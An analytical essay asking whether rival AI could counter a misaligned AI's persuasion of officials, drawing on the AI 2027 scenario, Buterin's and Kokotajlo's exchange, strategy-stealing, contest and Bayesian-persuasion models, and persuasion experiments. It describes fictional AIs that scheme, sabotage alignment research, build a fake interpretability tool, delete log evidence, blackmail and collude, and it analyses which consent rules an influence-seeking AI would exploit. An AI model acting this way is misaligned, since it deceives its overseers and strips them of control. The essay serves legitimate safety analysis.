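# Can Opponents with Their Own AI Offset a Misaligned AI's Persuasion of Institutions?

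## How Agent-5 wins over officials, and the reply that its opponents would have AI too

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a month-by-month story. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, which diverge at a committee vote in October 2027. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control of AI. In the "race" ending, a coalition of AIs takes over the world and kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend neither ending. When they published, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecast, and their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Senate Testimony Sept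 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

In the race ending, well before anyone dies, officials have a few months when they could still switch Agent-5 off. They don't, because it has won them over, mostly by giving good advice and lobbying well. One objection is that the story makes this too easy, because rival laboratories, watchdogs, journalists and opposing interest groups would also have powerful AI and would use it to respond.

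### What Agent-5 does

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors start out three to nine months behind it. The leading Chinese company is DeepCent. OpenBrain's models are named Agent-1 to Agent-5. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Agent-4 also schemes against the company to protect those goals. OpenBrain's staff find signs of this, but an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

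Agent-5 starts with office politics, which it learns from OpenBrain's Slack messages and email and practices better than any group of humans. Evidence that would make the Committee halt AI development never turns up, while evidence that would make it trust Agent-5 more arrives quickly and well polished. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly shows what a model is thinking. Agent-5 builds the tool to return accurate results in every test case but falsely report that Agent-5's own thoughts are benign. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the Committee isn't hard to persuade anyway, since its members have already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

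In December 2027 Agent-5 reaches the government. Cabinet members, top commanders and leading members of Congress get direct access to it, and nearly all of them spend hours a day using it. It is the best employee any of them has ever had, and better company than most people. Officials who use it outperform rivals who refuse to. At this stage Agent-5 exerts influence by slanting its advice a little and brokering favours. For example, it tells one official that a certain senator is interested in something and might support the official's agenda if the two worked together. It mostly follows the rules. In the scenario it may also use a little blackmail against an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. By the middle of 2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

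### The "Superpersuasion" box

AI 2027 addresses the objection that no machine could talk people into all this in a box headed "Superpersuasion". It is "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything". It allows that text on a screen might get someone to betray their country ("Well, maybe!"), but leaves this out of the story because it is uncertain whether even a superintelligence could do it to a typical person. A note to the box mentions the AI-box experiment, a game in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Players in the AI role have won some of these games and lost others.

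According to the box, Agent-5 instead relies on ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done very well. It gives better and faster advice than any other lobbyist, reacts sooner to events and predicts better how they will play out. Many important people already believed a plausible story about why it should be trusted, and Agent-5 can produce arguments and evidence for that story, and against competing ones, at superhuman speed. Officials also have other worries, such as the opposition party, voters, jobs and China. In the scenario, Agent-5 is much better than the best corporate lobbyists, but AI 2027 suggests that the events would make sense as written even if it were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma "as a typical corporate lobbyist".

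That claim creates problems for both sides of the argument. If a lobbyist of ordinary skill could win over officials, then Agent-5's power comes mainly from spending hours a day with them and controlling the evidence they see. An equally eloquent AI would not give its opponents the same access or control. On the other hand, ordinary lobbyists face other lobbyists and often lose, so AI 2027 needs to explain why nobody competent pushes back. The claim is also narrower than it looks, because a typical lobbyist cannot build an interpretability tool that passes every test and gives false results about one model. The thought experiment lowers Agent-5's political skill but not its technical superiority, which accounts for much of its persuasiveness in November 2027.

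It is hard to say how today's systems compare with a human lobbyist. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch judges that current systems persuade people better than professionals do in the laboratory, but probably not outside it.

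### The opponents in the story, and why they lose

OpenBrain has plenty of opponents in *AI 2027*. In July 2027, the trailing American companies have systems nearly as capable as OpenBrain's were in January. They see that they are no longer competitive and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because the President already backs OpenBrain. OpenBrain responds by releasing a cheap model that is far better than anything they sell. Agent-5 does not exist yet, so this is a case of a company with better access beating its competitors, as often happens in lobbying.

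The safety researchers inside OpenBrain start from a weak position. In May the company used new security rules to sideline or fire AI safety sympathisers, fearing they might blow the whistle. In September those who remain argue for shelving Agent-4 until they can test it further. They have real evidence. Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work, and probes of its internal activity keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. But all of it could have an innocent explanation, and DeepCent is two months behind. The company's leaders are interested but do nothing. The researchers take their case to the Oversight Committee and lose the vote, and their later memos join others that the company is already ignoring.

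The strongest opposition comes in October, when a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The public already disapproved of OpenBrain by 60% to 25%, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify the backlash. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. One American in five calls AI the country's most important problem. This is counter-mobilization, organised opposition that forms in response to another party's attempt at influence. It looks formidable, but it results in the Oversight Committee. The White House announces that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has proper oversight. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest. The race ending gives no outcome for the subpoenas.

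In the scenario, the press and the public can still stop the AI, provided they do so before Agent-5 arrives. In the slowdown ending, two votes differ and the same Committee decides 6–4 the other way. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment.

Opponents fare worse afterwards. In November China's leader, scared by what Chinese safety researchers have told him, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leadership asks the President why he should stop when he is winning, and he carries on. In December a few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. Their evidence is that its advice arguably plays down options that go against its interests, which is hard to prove. The public remembers earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock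 market crashes, none of which happened, and discounts the new ones. A footnote sketches how the argument goes in 2028. A critic says that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases (documents arguing that a system is safe) and that he may have found flawed assumptions in them. The other person replies that the assumptions seem fine and that he should admit he was wrong.

Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI of early 2028, really understands what is happening. It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself if it had the chance. But DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, and the two systems agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

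Hardly any of these opponents uses AI against OpenBrain or its models, though the propaganda bots do so crudely. The strongest example comes from inside the company, where the older and weaker Agent-3 helped catch Agent-4 in September, with findings good enough to split the Committee. Nobody at a rival laboratory, a newspaper or a congressional office does anything similar in the race ending.

### Buterin's reply

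Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticized this gap three months later in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He accepts the scenario's fast timeline for the sake of argument, though his own is longer. He objects that the scenario's leading AI rapidly gains godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. That fits badly with a world in which, according to *AI 2027* itself, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. He proposes examining what happens when both sides get the new powers.

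He discusses defences against bioweapons, hacking and persuasion, and the first two depend on the third. Air filters, virus sensors and secure software protect people only if someone builds them. If an AI convinced enough people that such defences were unnecessary, or that anyone trying to build them was a criminal, it would not have to defeat the defences.

Buterin thinks two things could help against such a persuader. The first is a less monolithic supply of information. He thinks the internet is already slowly fragmenting as people move on from Twitter, and he approves, though the process is chaotic. The second is a protective assistant, an AI that works for the listener and warns of manipulation or presents the other side. He wants it to run on the person's own device and be explicitly loyal to that person. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone,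 and suggests scam protection as a natural market for testing the idea. He wants a person facing a superintelligent persuader to have "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" on their side.

He concedes that giving everybody such an assistant within a few years would be very difficult. But if everything important happens within one election cycle, as the story implies, perhaps only the direct decision-makers need one: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and certain others in the companies. In his experience, many such people are already comfortable consulting several AIs. This is the most practical part of his reply, because an AI that works within the existing political system, as Agent-5 does, has to get past consent points, the people or bodies that must agree before an action can go ahead. In the race ending, these are the Oversight Committee, the President and the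 military command. There are few of them, and a government could equip them quickly if it wanted to.

Buterin's argument depends heavily on the analyser being only "slightly" weaker than the persuader. He expects defence against hacking to win in the long run because a developer with a good enough bug-finder can remove the flaws before releasing the software. He offers no comparable reason why a weaker analyser should be able to detect manipulation by a stronger persuader. An official who consults several AIs also gains little if they all share a blind spot, or if he favours the one he likes talking to. Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and says defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least somewhat keeps up, as roughly happens in the race ending.

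### Kokotajlo's answer

A day later Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay with passage-by-passage comments. He too dislikes the idea that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and hope it is aligned, and he agrees that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology. But he objects to Buterin's proposal to equip decision-makers with slightly weaker AI analysers, because he says they would not get them. No rival of OpenBrain has an AI that is both trustworthy and only slightly less capable. DeepCent may have one that could compete, but DeepCent raced as hard as OpenBrain did, so its AI is misaligned too. He adds that American leaders would not trust a Chinese-designed analyser, "nor should they".

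Any one of these obstacles would make the plan fail, but some depend more than others on the details of the scenario. The lack of a near-equal rival is largely an assumption about the market. Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leading companies buy up, partner with or squash the others, which the published race ending does not say. He admits that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. The distrust of a Chinese system is political and would probably persist in most scenarios.

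Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree most on the technical question of whether a trustworthy AI would be available. Buterin assumes that somebody can build an assistant that is loyal to its user. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo thinks some academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but that by then it would be too late, and Agent-5 could hamper them with regulation and distractions. His co-author Eli Lifland suggested a more hopeful way to frame the problem. To him, whether humans can evaluate an AI's alignment by 2028 seems more important than whether they can build an aligned AI themselves. An official who can tell which of two AIs is lying has less need for a loyal one.

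Other commenters asked who would build the defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, had not read Buterin's essay, but he asked people who expect defensive AI to keep pace why nobody had yet built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. One example is weak evidence, but the ability to build a defence does not mean that anyone has built it or that the people who need it are using it. Abram Demski, another commenter, noted that in this story the defensive technology would come from the misaligned AIs, which could do a poor job of it. Tom Davidson thought this might give them away, because human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted it, replying that a few people would conclude that the AI was evil but would not be able to build a consensus, because its choices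 would look reasonable enough to everyone else.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario written in collaboration with the AI Futures Project team, gives OpenBrain closer competition, with two strong American rivals each only one month behind. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the rivals merge, and the President orders their model, Elara-3, and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it casts doubt on Elara-3 by pointing to Elara-3's own most suspicious behaviour. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House still shuts Agent-4 down, because it will not keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

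So the rival AI only has to raise enough doubt among the right officials, which is a lower bar than Kokotajlo's comments suggest. The shutdown does not end the danger, because Agent-4 has meanwhile let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has formed an alliance with DeepCent's model. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the government reacts somewhat more competently, so the better result cannot be credited to the close rival alone. Because the scenario is fiction, it is at most evidence that people who take *AI 2027* seriously find it plausible that a near-equal competitor would change the outcome.

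### What has to hold for the reply to work

Buterin makes a version of the argument, here called the symmetry claim, that opponents using comparable AI would cancel most of a misaligned AI's advantage in persuasion. How much they would have to cancel depends on the persuasion lead, which is how much further one system can move the same audience than its rivals can, given equal access. This differs from lead time, which is how many weeks or months one developer's best system is ahead of the best system its opponents can use. A developer could be half a year ahead with a system that is barely more persuasive, or only weeks ahead with one that is much more persuasive.

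For any one opponent, the claim needs all of the following:

1. The opponent has comparable AI. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 and, at first, Agent-5 to itself, so outsiders have to rely on weaker models.
2. That AI serves the opponent. It might have hidden goals of its own, or it might engage in collusion, which is secret cooperation between AI systems against the humans who rely on them.
3. The opponent notices what is happening. A synthetic campaign, in which someone presents messages or identities produced by AI as independent human opinion, at least takes place where others can see it. Agent-5 talks to officials in private.
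4. The opponent gets a hearing. This takes time with the official, or with somebody the official listens to, and Agent-5 already has hours of it every day.
5. The rebuttal moves people. It competes with an adviser who has been useful to them, and if they accept it they may have to give up a lead over China.
6. All this happens in time. The memo leaks in October 2027, and the authors call December probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of control. That leaves the opponents less than three months.

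Even if each of the six conditions is likely to hold, all six together may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% probability of holding and that they are independent. The probability that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If one success is enough and there are five opponents whose chances are also independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. This is the best argument for Buterin's plurality of sources, and it works even if no opponent is especially strong.

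The argument holds only if the opponents would fail for different reasons, and Demski doubted that they would. He wrote that even hundreds or thousands of top AI companies would all be training their systems with similar methods on similar data. If that leaves every opponent's AI misaligned in the same way, or if one trusted adviser keeps all the opponents out of the same office, five opponents have no better chance than one.

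## When copying a rival's strategy cancels it, in theory

The symmetry claim is a special case of an older idea. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the claim that for any strategy an unaligned (misaligned) AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much. He wants the humans' influence to be "flexible", meaning they can decide later how to use it.

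The name comes from game theory. In some board games, such as Hex, the player who moves second provably has no winning strategy. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move, which never hurts in these games, and then use her strategy himself. Both players would be sure to win, which is impossible. The proof shows that a good strategy exists for the first player, but not what it is.

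Christiano needed the assumption for an argument by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together keep 99%.

He lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The first is that alignment is difficult, so that people can build capable AI but can't get it to work for them. The others are:

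- values that drift over the generations
- alignment problems other than the AI one
- human fragility, since an AI can threaten people who need to stay alive
- persuasion as a form of fragility
- asymmetric persuasion
- bargaining whose outcome depends on what the parties value
- recklessness
- AIs that find it easier than humans do to act together
- strange effects of simulations
- people who care about things other than the long-run future

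Persuasion is on the list twice. First, an aligned AI takes its direction from people, so anyone who manipulates those people also misdirects the AI, whereas an unaligned AI doesn't have this weakness. Second, persuasion can favor one side if it is easier to win people over to some goals than to others. Both problems apply to an official who has his own AI but spends his day talking to Agent-5. If Agent-5 has convinced him that its critics are cranks, his own loyal AI may conclude that he doesn't want to hear from them. An honest opponent that wants officials to judge correctly also can't copy a strategy of fabricating evidence without giving up that goal.

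In the comments under the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that humans may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it, and that an AI which respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would learn from an even smarter AI, so it would know whatever unaligned AIs know about which resources are worth having, and the user would not have to work this out. That may be a fair answer for money or computing power, but it helps less with persuasion, because the other side is attacking the user's own judgement. Christiano was particularly worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time", and he thought this probably belonged on his list. This is roughly what officials do in the race ending.

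Wei Dai also thought "assumption" was a misleading word, because the practical proposal is to work towards making the claim true. Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name.

### How much an advantage in strength is worth

Even when both sides can use the same methods, one may use them better. Economists describe such struggles with a contest function, a formula that turns the efforts of two rivals into each one's probability of winning. The most common one, which Gordon Tullock applied to lobbying, is

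p = xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

Here x and y are the strengths of the two sides, and p is the probability that the side with strength x wins. If the two sides are equally strong, p is 50% for any value of r.

The exponent r measures how reliably the stronger side wins. *Contest Functions*, a survey of these formulas by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes it as a measure of noise. When r is close to zero, the outcome is almost entirely random. As r grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its lead.

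| Strength ratio x/y | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 55% | 59% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |

So a persuader that is one and a half times as strong as its rival could be slightly favoured or almost certain to win. Experiments measure how far a message moves people's opinions, but they don't directly measure the strength ratio or r.

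Repetition is one reason to expect a high r. Suppose an official's view depends on which adviser wins most of 25 separate conversations, and one adviser has a 60% chance of winning each. That adviser wins the majority about 85% of the time. A contest that looks like r = 1 in a single conversation therefore looks more like r = 4 over a few weeks. This assumes that the conversations are independent, which they won't quite be, but it suggests that a laboratory study of one conversation could understate how much a small persuasion lead helps a daily adviser.

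Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Persuasion as a contest*, derived contest functions from the way an audience weighs evidence, and found that the truth and the audience's biases matter as well as the two sides' resources. Vaidya and Skaperdas (2019), in *Contested Political Persuasion*, applied the approach to lobbyists trying to persuade the head of an agency. Their basic case is a trial. The judge starts with a belief about the defendant's guilt, sees the evidence from each side, and updates by Bayes' rule. In one version, her final odds are her original odds multiplied by the ratio of the two sides' evidence raised to a power like r.

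Suppose an official is 80% confident that Agent-5 is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. If both sides produce equally strong evidence, the ratio is 1 and he stays at 80%. To bring him down to 50%, the opponents need evidence four times as strong as Agent-5's if r is 1, or about 1.4 times as strong if r is 4. A high r helps whichever side has stronger evidence, so it could help the opponents. They also benefit from being right, because in the model the side that argues for the truth gets more evidence for the same effort. But the model's judge sees only the evidence, not how much effort each side put into it or how it was produced. A good official who knew that one side could manufacture polished evidence with almost no effort would discount that evidence.

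Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that under the ratio formula a side that makes no effort loses everything, so neither side ever gives up. He proposed a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, and a side that does nothing keeps some chance of winning. He thought this formula suited contests where information is imperfect and the winner gets tired or distracted.

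In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side with more at stake spends about 66 and gets 93% of the prize. The other spends nothing and keeps 7%, worth about 7. If it matched its opponent's effort, it would spend about 66 to get half the prize, worth 50, so it does better by giving up. A newspaper or a small watchdog could be in this position against an AI whose survival depends on the outcome. Humanity has at least as much at stake as the AI, but each opponent would receive only a small part of the benefit of stopping it.

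The organiser of a contest can counteract this. Jia and colleagues report that an organiser who wants to maximise the contestants' effort should give extra weight to the one who values the prize less. Otherwise that contestant makes less effort, which lets the stronger one ease off too. The result is about effort, not truth, but officials could apply the same idea by reserving time for weaker advisers.

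### When rivalry brings out the truth

Contest functions capture little of how a listener interprets the advisers' motives. Other economists have studied this directly and found more encouraging results, though these hold only under demanding conditions.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the decision-maker can verify what they tell her. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. Suppose a buyer knows that a company can prove how safe its product is. A company with an excellent result will show it, so the buyer takes silence as a bad sign. A company with a fairly good result then shows it too, to avoid being taken for a worse one, and so on, until only companies with the worst results have any reason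 to keep quiet.

This reasoning fails if the decision-maker is naive or ill-informed, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to make up for that. Competition can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to reveal what the other would rather hide.

Officials in *AI 2027* are the ill-informed kind of listener. They don't know what Agent-5 wants, which is the point in dispute, or what evidence it could have produced but didn't. They therefore depend on an opponent whose interests conflict with Agent-5's and whose claims they can check. The conflict of interests is weaker than it looks. Rival laboratories want OpenBrain's customers, but they would also suffer if officials concluded that the industry's usual training methods produce misaligned AI. DeepCent-2 answers to different people than Agent-5 does, yet still colludes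 with it. Claims are also hard to check, since the researchers' evidence against Agent-4 could have an innocent explanation and the fake interpretability tool passes every test. Economists have modeled advisers who can misreport at some cost, and found that part of the truth can stay hidden even when two equally informed advisers have opposed interests.

An adviser can persuade without lying. In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, one party chooses which tests to run and the listener sees the honest results. The standard example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor picks an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It therefore points to guilt in 60% of cases (the 30% who are guilty, plus three-sevenths of the 70% who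 are innocent). In each of those cases the chance of guilt is exactly half, so the judge convicts, even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

If a defence lawyer can also order any test, she will add one that weakens the prosecutor's case, and he will respond with another. In equilibrium the tests reveal everything, so the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, studied this kind of unrestricted choice in general and found that more competition tends to increase the amount of information revealed.

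But the freedom to run any test is essential. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that without assumptions about who can find out what, the effect of competition is ambiguous. It also identifies the condition under which competing advisers always reveal at least as much as colluding ones would, whatever the advisers want. Roughly, each adviser must be able to supply any missing information alone, whatever the others do. An outsider who can't examine Agent-5 doesn't meet this condition, however well his own AI argues. Agent-4 and Elara-3 come closer to meeting it in the later scenario, where they test each other, though Agent-4's tampering with its logs is an obstacle.

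Some experimental evidence supports the basic result. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared a laboratory game with one adviser to a game with two who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two competing advisers revealed more in total than the single adviser. But the experimenters set rules about what each adviser could reveal, and nobody sets such rules for Agent-5.

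Having more rivals also helps, but perhaps slowly. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models advisers who compete to have a listener choose their proposal. Each reveals more as the number of advisers grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many advisers.

A busy official may not need to hear every side if he can choose whom to consult. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a listener deals with only one adviser, but she chooses that adviser after all of them have committed to how they will reveal information. If the advisers are even slightly uncertain about one another's preferences, she gets the full benefit of what they know, because each has to compete to be picked. In the race ending, an official can't easily go elsewhere, since officials who refuse to use Agent-5 fall behind those who accept it. Nobody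 can hold Agent-5 to an advance commitment about how it will reveal information, either.

### Rival elites with equally cheap persuasion

These models involve a small audience. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, instead modelled elites who use AI to shift the opinions of a whole public. An elite needs majority support to carry out its preferred policy, and can win that support at a cost that rises steeply with the number of people it has to persuade. That preference can change from one period to the next.

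A single elite tends to push the public towards an even split. It does this because when opinion is close to 50%, it can cheaply tip the majority either way if its own preferences change, not because it likes division. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves the public there faster.

When two opposed elites take turns in power, an even split also helps the rival. The elite in power may therefore prefer what Kunievsky calls a semi-lock, a majority just large enough that the other side won't find it worth overturning. Suppose that getting the right policy is worth 1 and that moving a share d of the public costs 10d². The rival will move at most about 32% of the public, because 10 × 0.32² is about 1, so a policy with 82% support is safe for that period. If persuasion is ten times as expensive, the rival will move at most 10%, and 60% support is enough. If the cost falls below 4d², moving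 half the public is worthwhile for the rival, and even unanimous support isn't safe.

This agrees with Kunievsky's long-run simulations, in which high costs can preserve broad agreement and low costs for both sides drive opinion towards an even split. Equal access to AI leaves a public that whoever is in power can sway, rather than restoring earlier opinion. That is better than a lock-in, but such a public is a poor basis for stopping anything for long.

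The model's assumptions favor the opposition, which is certain to get its turn in power and can persuade as easily as its rival. Agent-5's opponents have neither guarantee. If one side can persuade more easily than the other, the size of a safe majority depends on how hard persuasion is for the rival. An AI that persuades easily could build 60% support and be secure against opponents who still find persuasion as hard as it used to be.

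### A committee vote and five consents

The outcome a persuader needs can matter more than how well each side persuades. In a ten-member committee, the size of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, a proposal might need six votes to pass. If each member independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, it passes about 38% of the time. If the AI can raise each member's chance by ten points, to 60%, the proposal passes about 63% of the time, a gain of about 25 points.

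If everyone stays at 50% but the AI continues unless its opponents find six votes to stop it, instead of needing six votes to continue, it survives about 62% of the time. Making continuation the default gives the AI nearly all the benefit of its better persuasion, because the committee splits five to five in about a quarter of cases and the AI now continues after a tie. This resembles ordinary lobbying, in which the status quo usually survives.

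The effect is much larger when several people must all agree. Suppose an action needs the consent of five people. If the AI has a 60% chance of persuading each one, it gets all five consents about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If instead the opponents need five consents to stop the AI, and have a 40% chance with each person, they succeed about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

| AI's chance with each person | AI gets six votes of ten | AI gets all five consents | AI continues because opponents miss at least one of five consents |
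|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 3% | 97% |
| 60% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| 80% | 97% | 33% | 99.97% |

If Agent-5 has a 60% chance of persuading each person, it therefore has an 8% chance of getting its way when it must collect all five consents, and a 99% chance when its opponents must. To have an even chance of getting all five, it needs about an 87% chance with each person. In the contest formula, that takes a strength ratio of 6.7 if r is 1, or 1.6 if r is 4. Opponents who must collect all five consents can be slightly better persuaders than Agent-5 and still almost always lose.

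So an AI trying to gain influence should look for actions that need no new consent, and for rules that require others to get consent before they interfere. A government that wanted to protect itself would instead require several people to renew the AI's permission at regular intervals. Refusals would also have to last, because an AI that could try again every month, with an independent 8% chance of success each time, would have a better than even chance of succeeding within nine months.

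Majority rule has another weakness, which more truthful information doesn't fix. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in the *American Economic Review*, showed that a politician who controls what information voters get can pass a proposal that leaves all of them worse off. Suppose three members vote on a project that will make one of them lose 3 and the other two gain 1 each. Nobody knows who the loser will be, and each member is equally likely to be the one, so each expects to lose a third on average. Without more information, they all vote no. If the politician truthfully reveals who the loser is, the other two vote yes, and the project passes every time. A rival adviser has no false claim to rebut. If the project needed all three votes, no information could get it passed, because each member would vote yes only if he put his own chance of being the loser at 25% or less, and the three chances must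 add up to 100%.

The figures for votes and consents all assume that people decide independently, but five officials who rely on the same adviser may not. In the extreme case, they all accept its recommendation or all reject it, and the AI gets its five consents 60% of the time instead of 8%. If they follow the shared advice half the time and judge independently otherwise, it gets them about 34% of the time. A shared adviser matters little for the ten-member committee, where the AI's chance of success falls from 63% to 60% in the extreme case. The damage is greatest where a government has relied on several separate vetoes.

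A shared source could, in principle, help the opponents too. If they won over the one adviser that all five officials trust, their chance of stopping the AI would rise from 1% to 40%, but in the race ending that adviser is Agent-5.

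## What experiments show about a lead in persuasion

A contest function takes each side's strength as given. Experiments can roughly estimate those strengths, at least for recent AI systems talking to ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. The study, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers registered the plan for each experiment in advance.

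### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI arguing for the proposal, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. Half the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The results are percentage-point shifts, meaning the change in rating measured against the control group.

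Every group of human persuaders except the ordinary laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed at the same task for three weeks. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held around 10,000 or more such conversations.

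| Human persuaders | Their shift (points) | AI's margin over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own shift was therefore about 12.9 points. Its margin over the debaters depends somewhat on how it is estimated. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, the margin was 6.0 points instead of 4.6. They also looked for individuals who could match the AI and found none. The best of 275 people in the first two experiments achieved a shift of about 9.9 points.

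That person was one of 43 debaters who came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw how much each of their own conversations had changed the listener's view. They could pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI's margin fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

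In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that the AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, though the sums were small.

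Most of the effect had faded when the researchers recontacted their listeners in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four or five months. Unlike an opponent who gets one meeting, an adviser who talks to officials every day can keep renewing such an effect.

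Earlier research found almost no lead on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was only 0.02 standard deviations, though results varied considerably between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several studies used GPT-3. Seven of the twelve comparisons also used a single fixed message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed several factors together, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. They warn that twelve data points are too few to rely on for this result, but it fits what the newer experiments found about the source of AI's advantage.

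### A lead made mostly of volume

The elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to human length and speed. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way. The full-speed AI beat the same debaters by 4.1 points.

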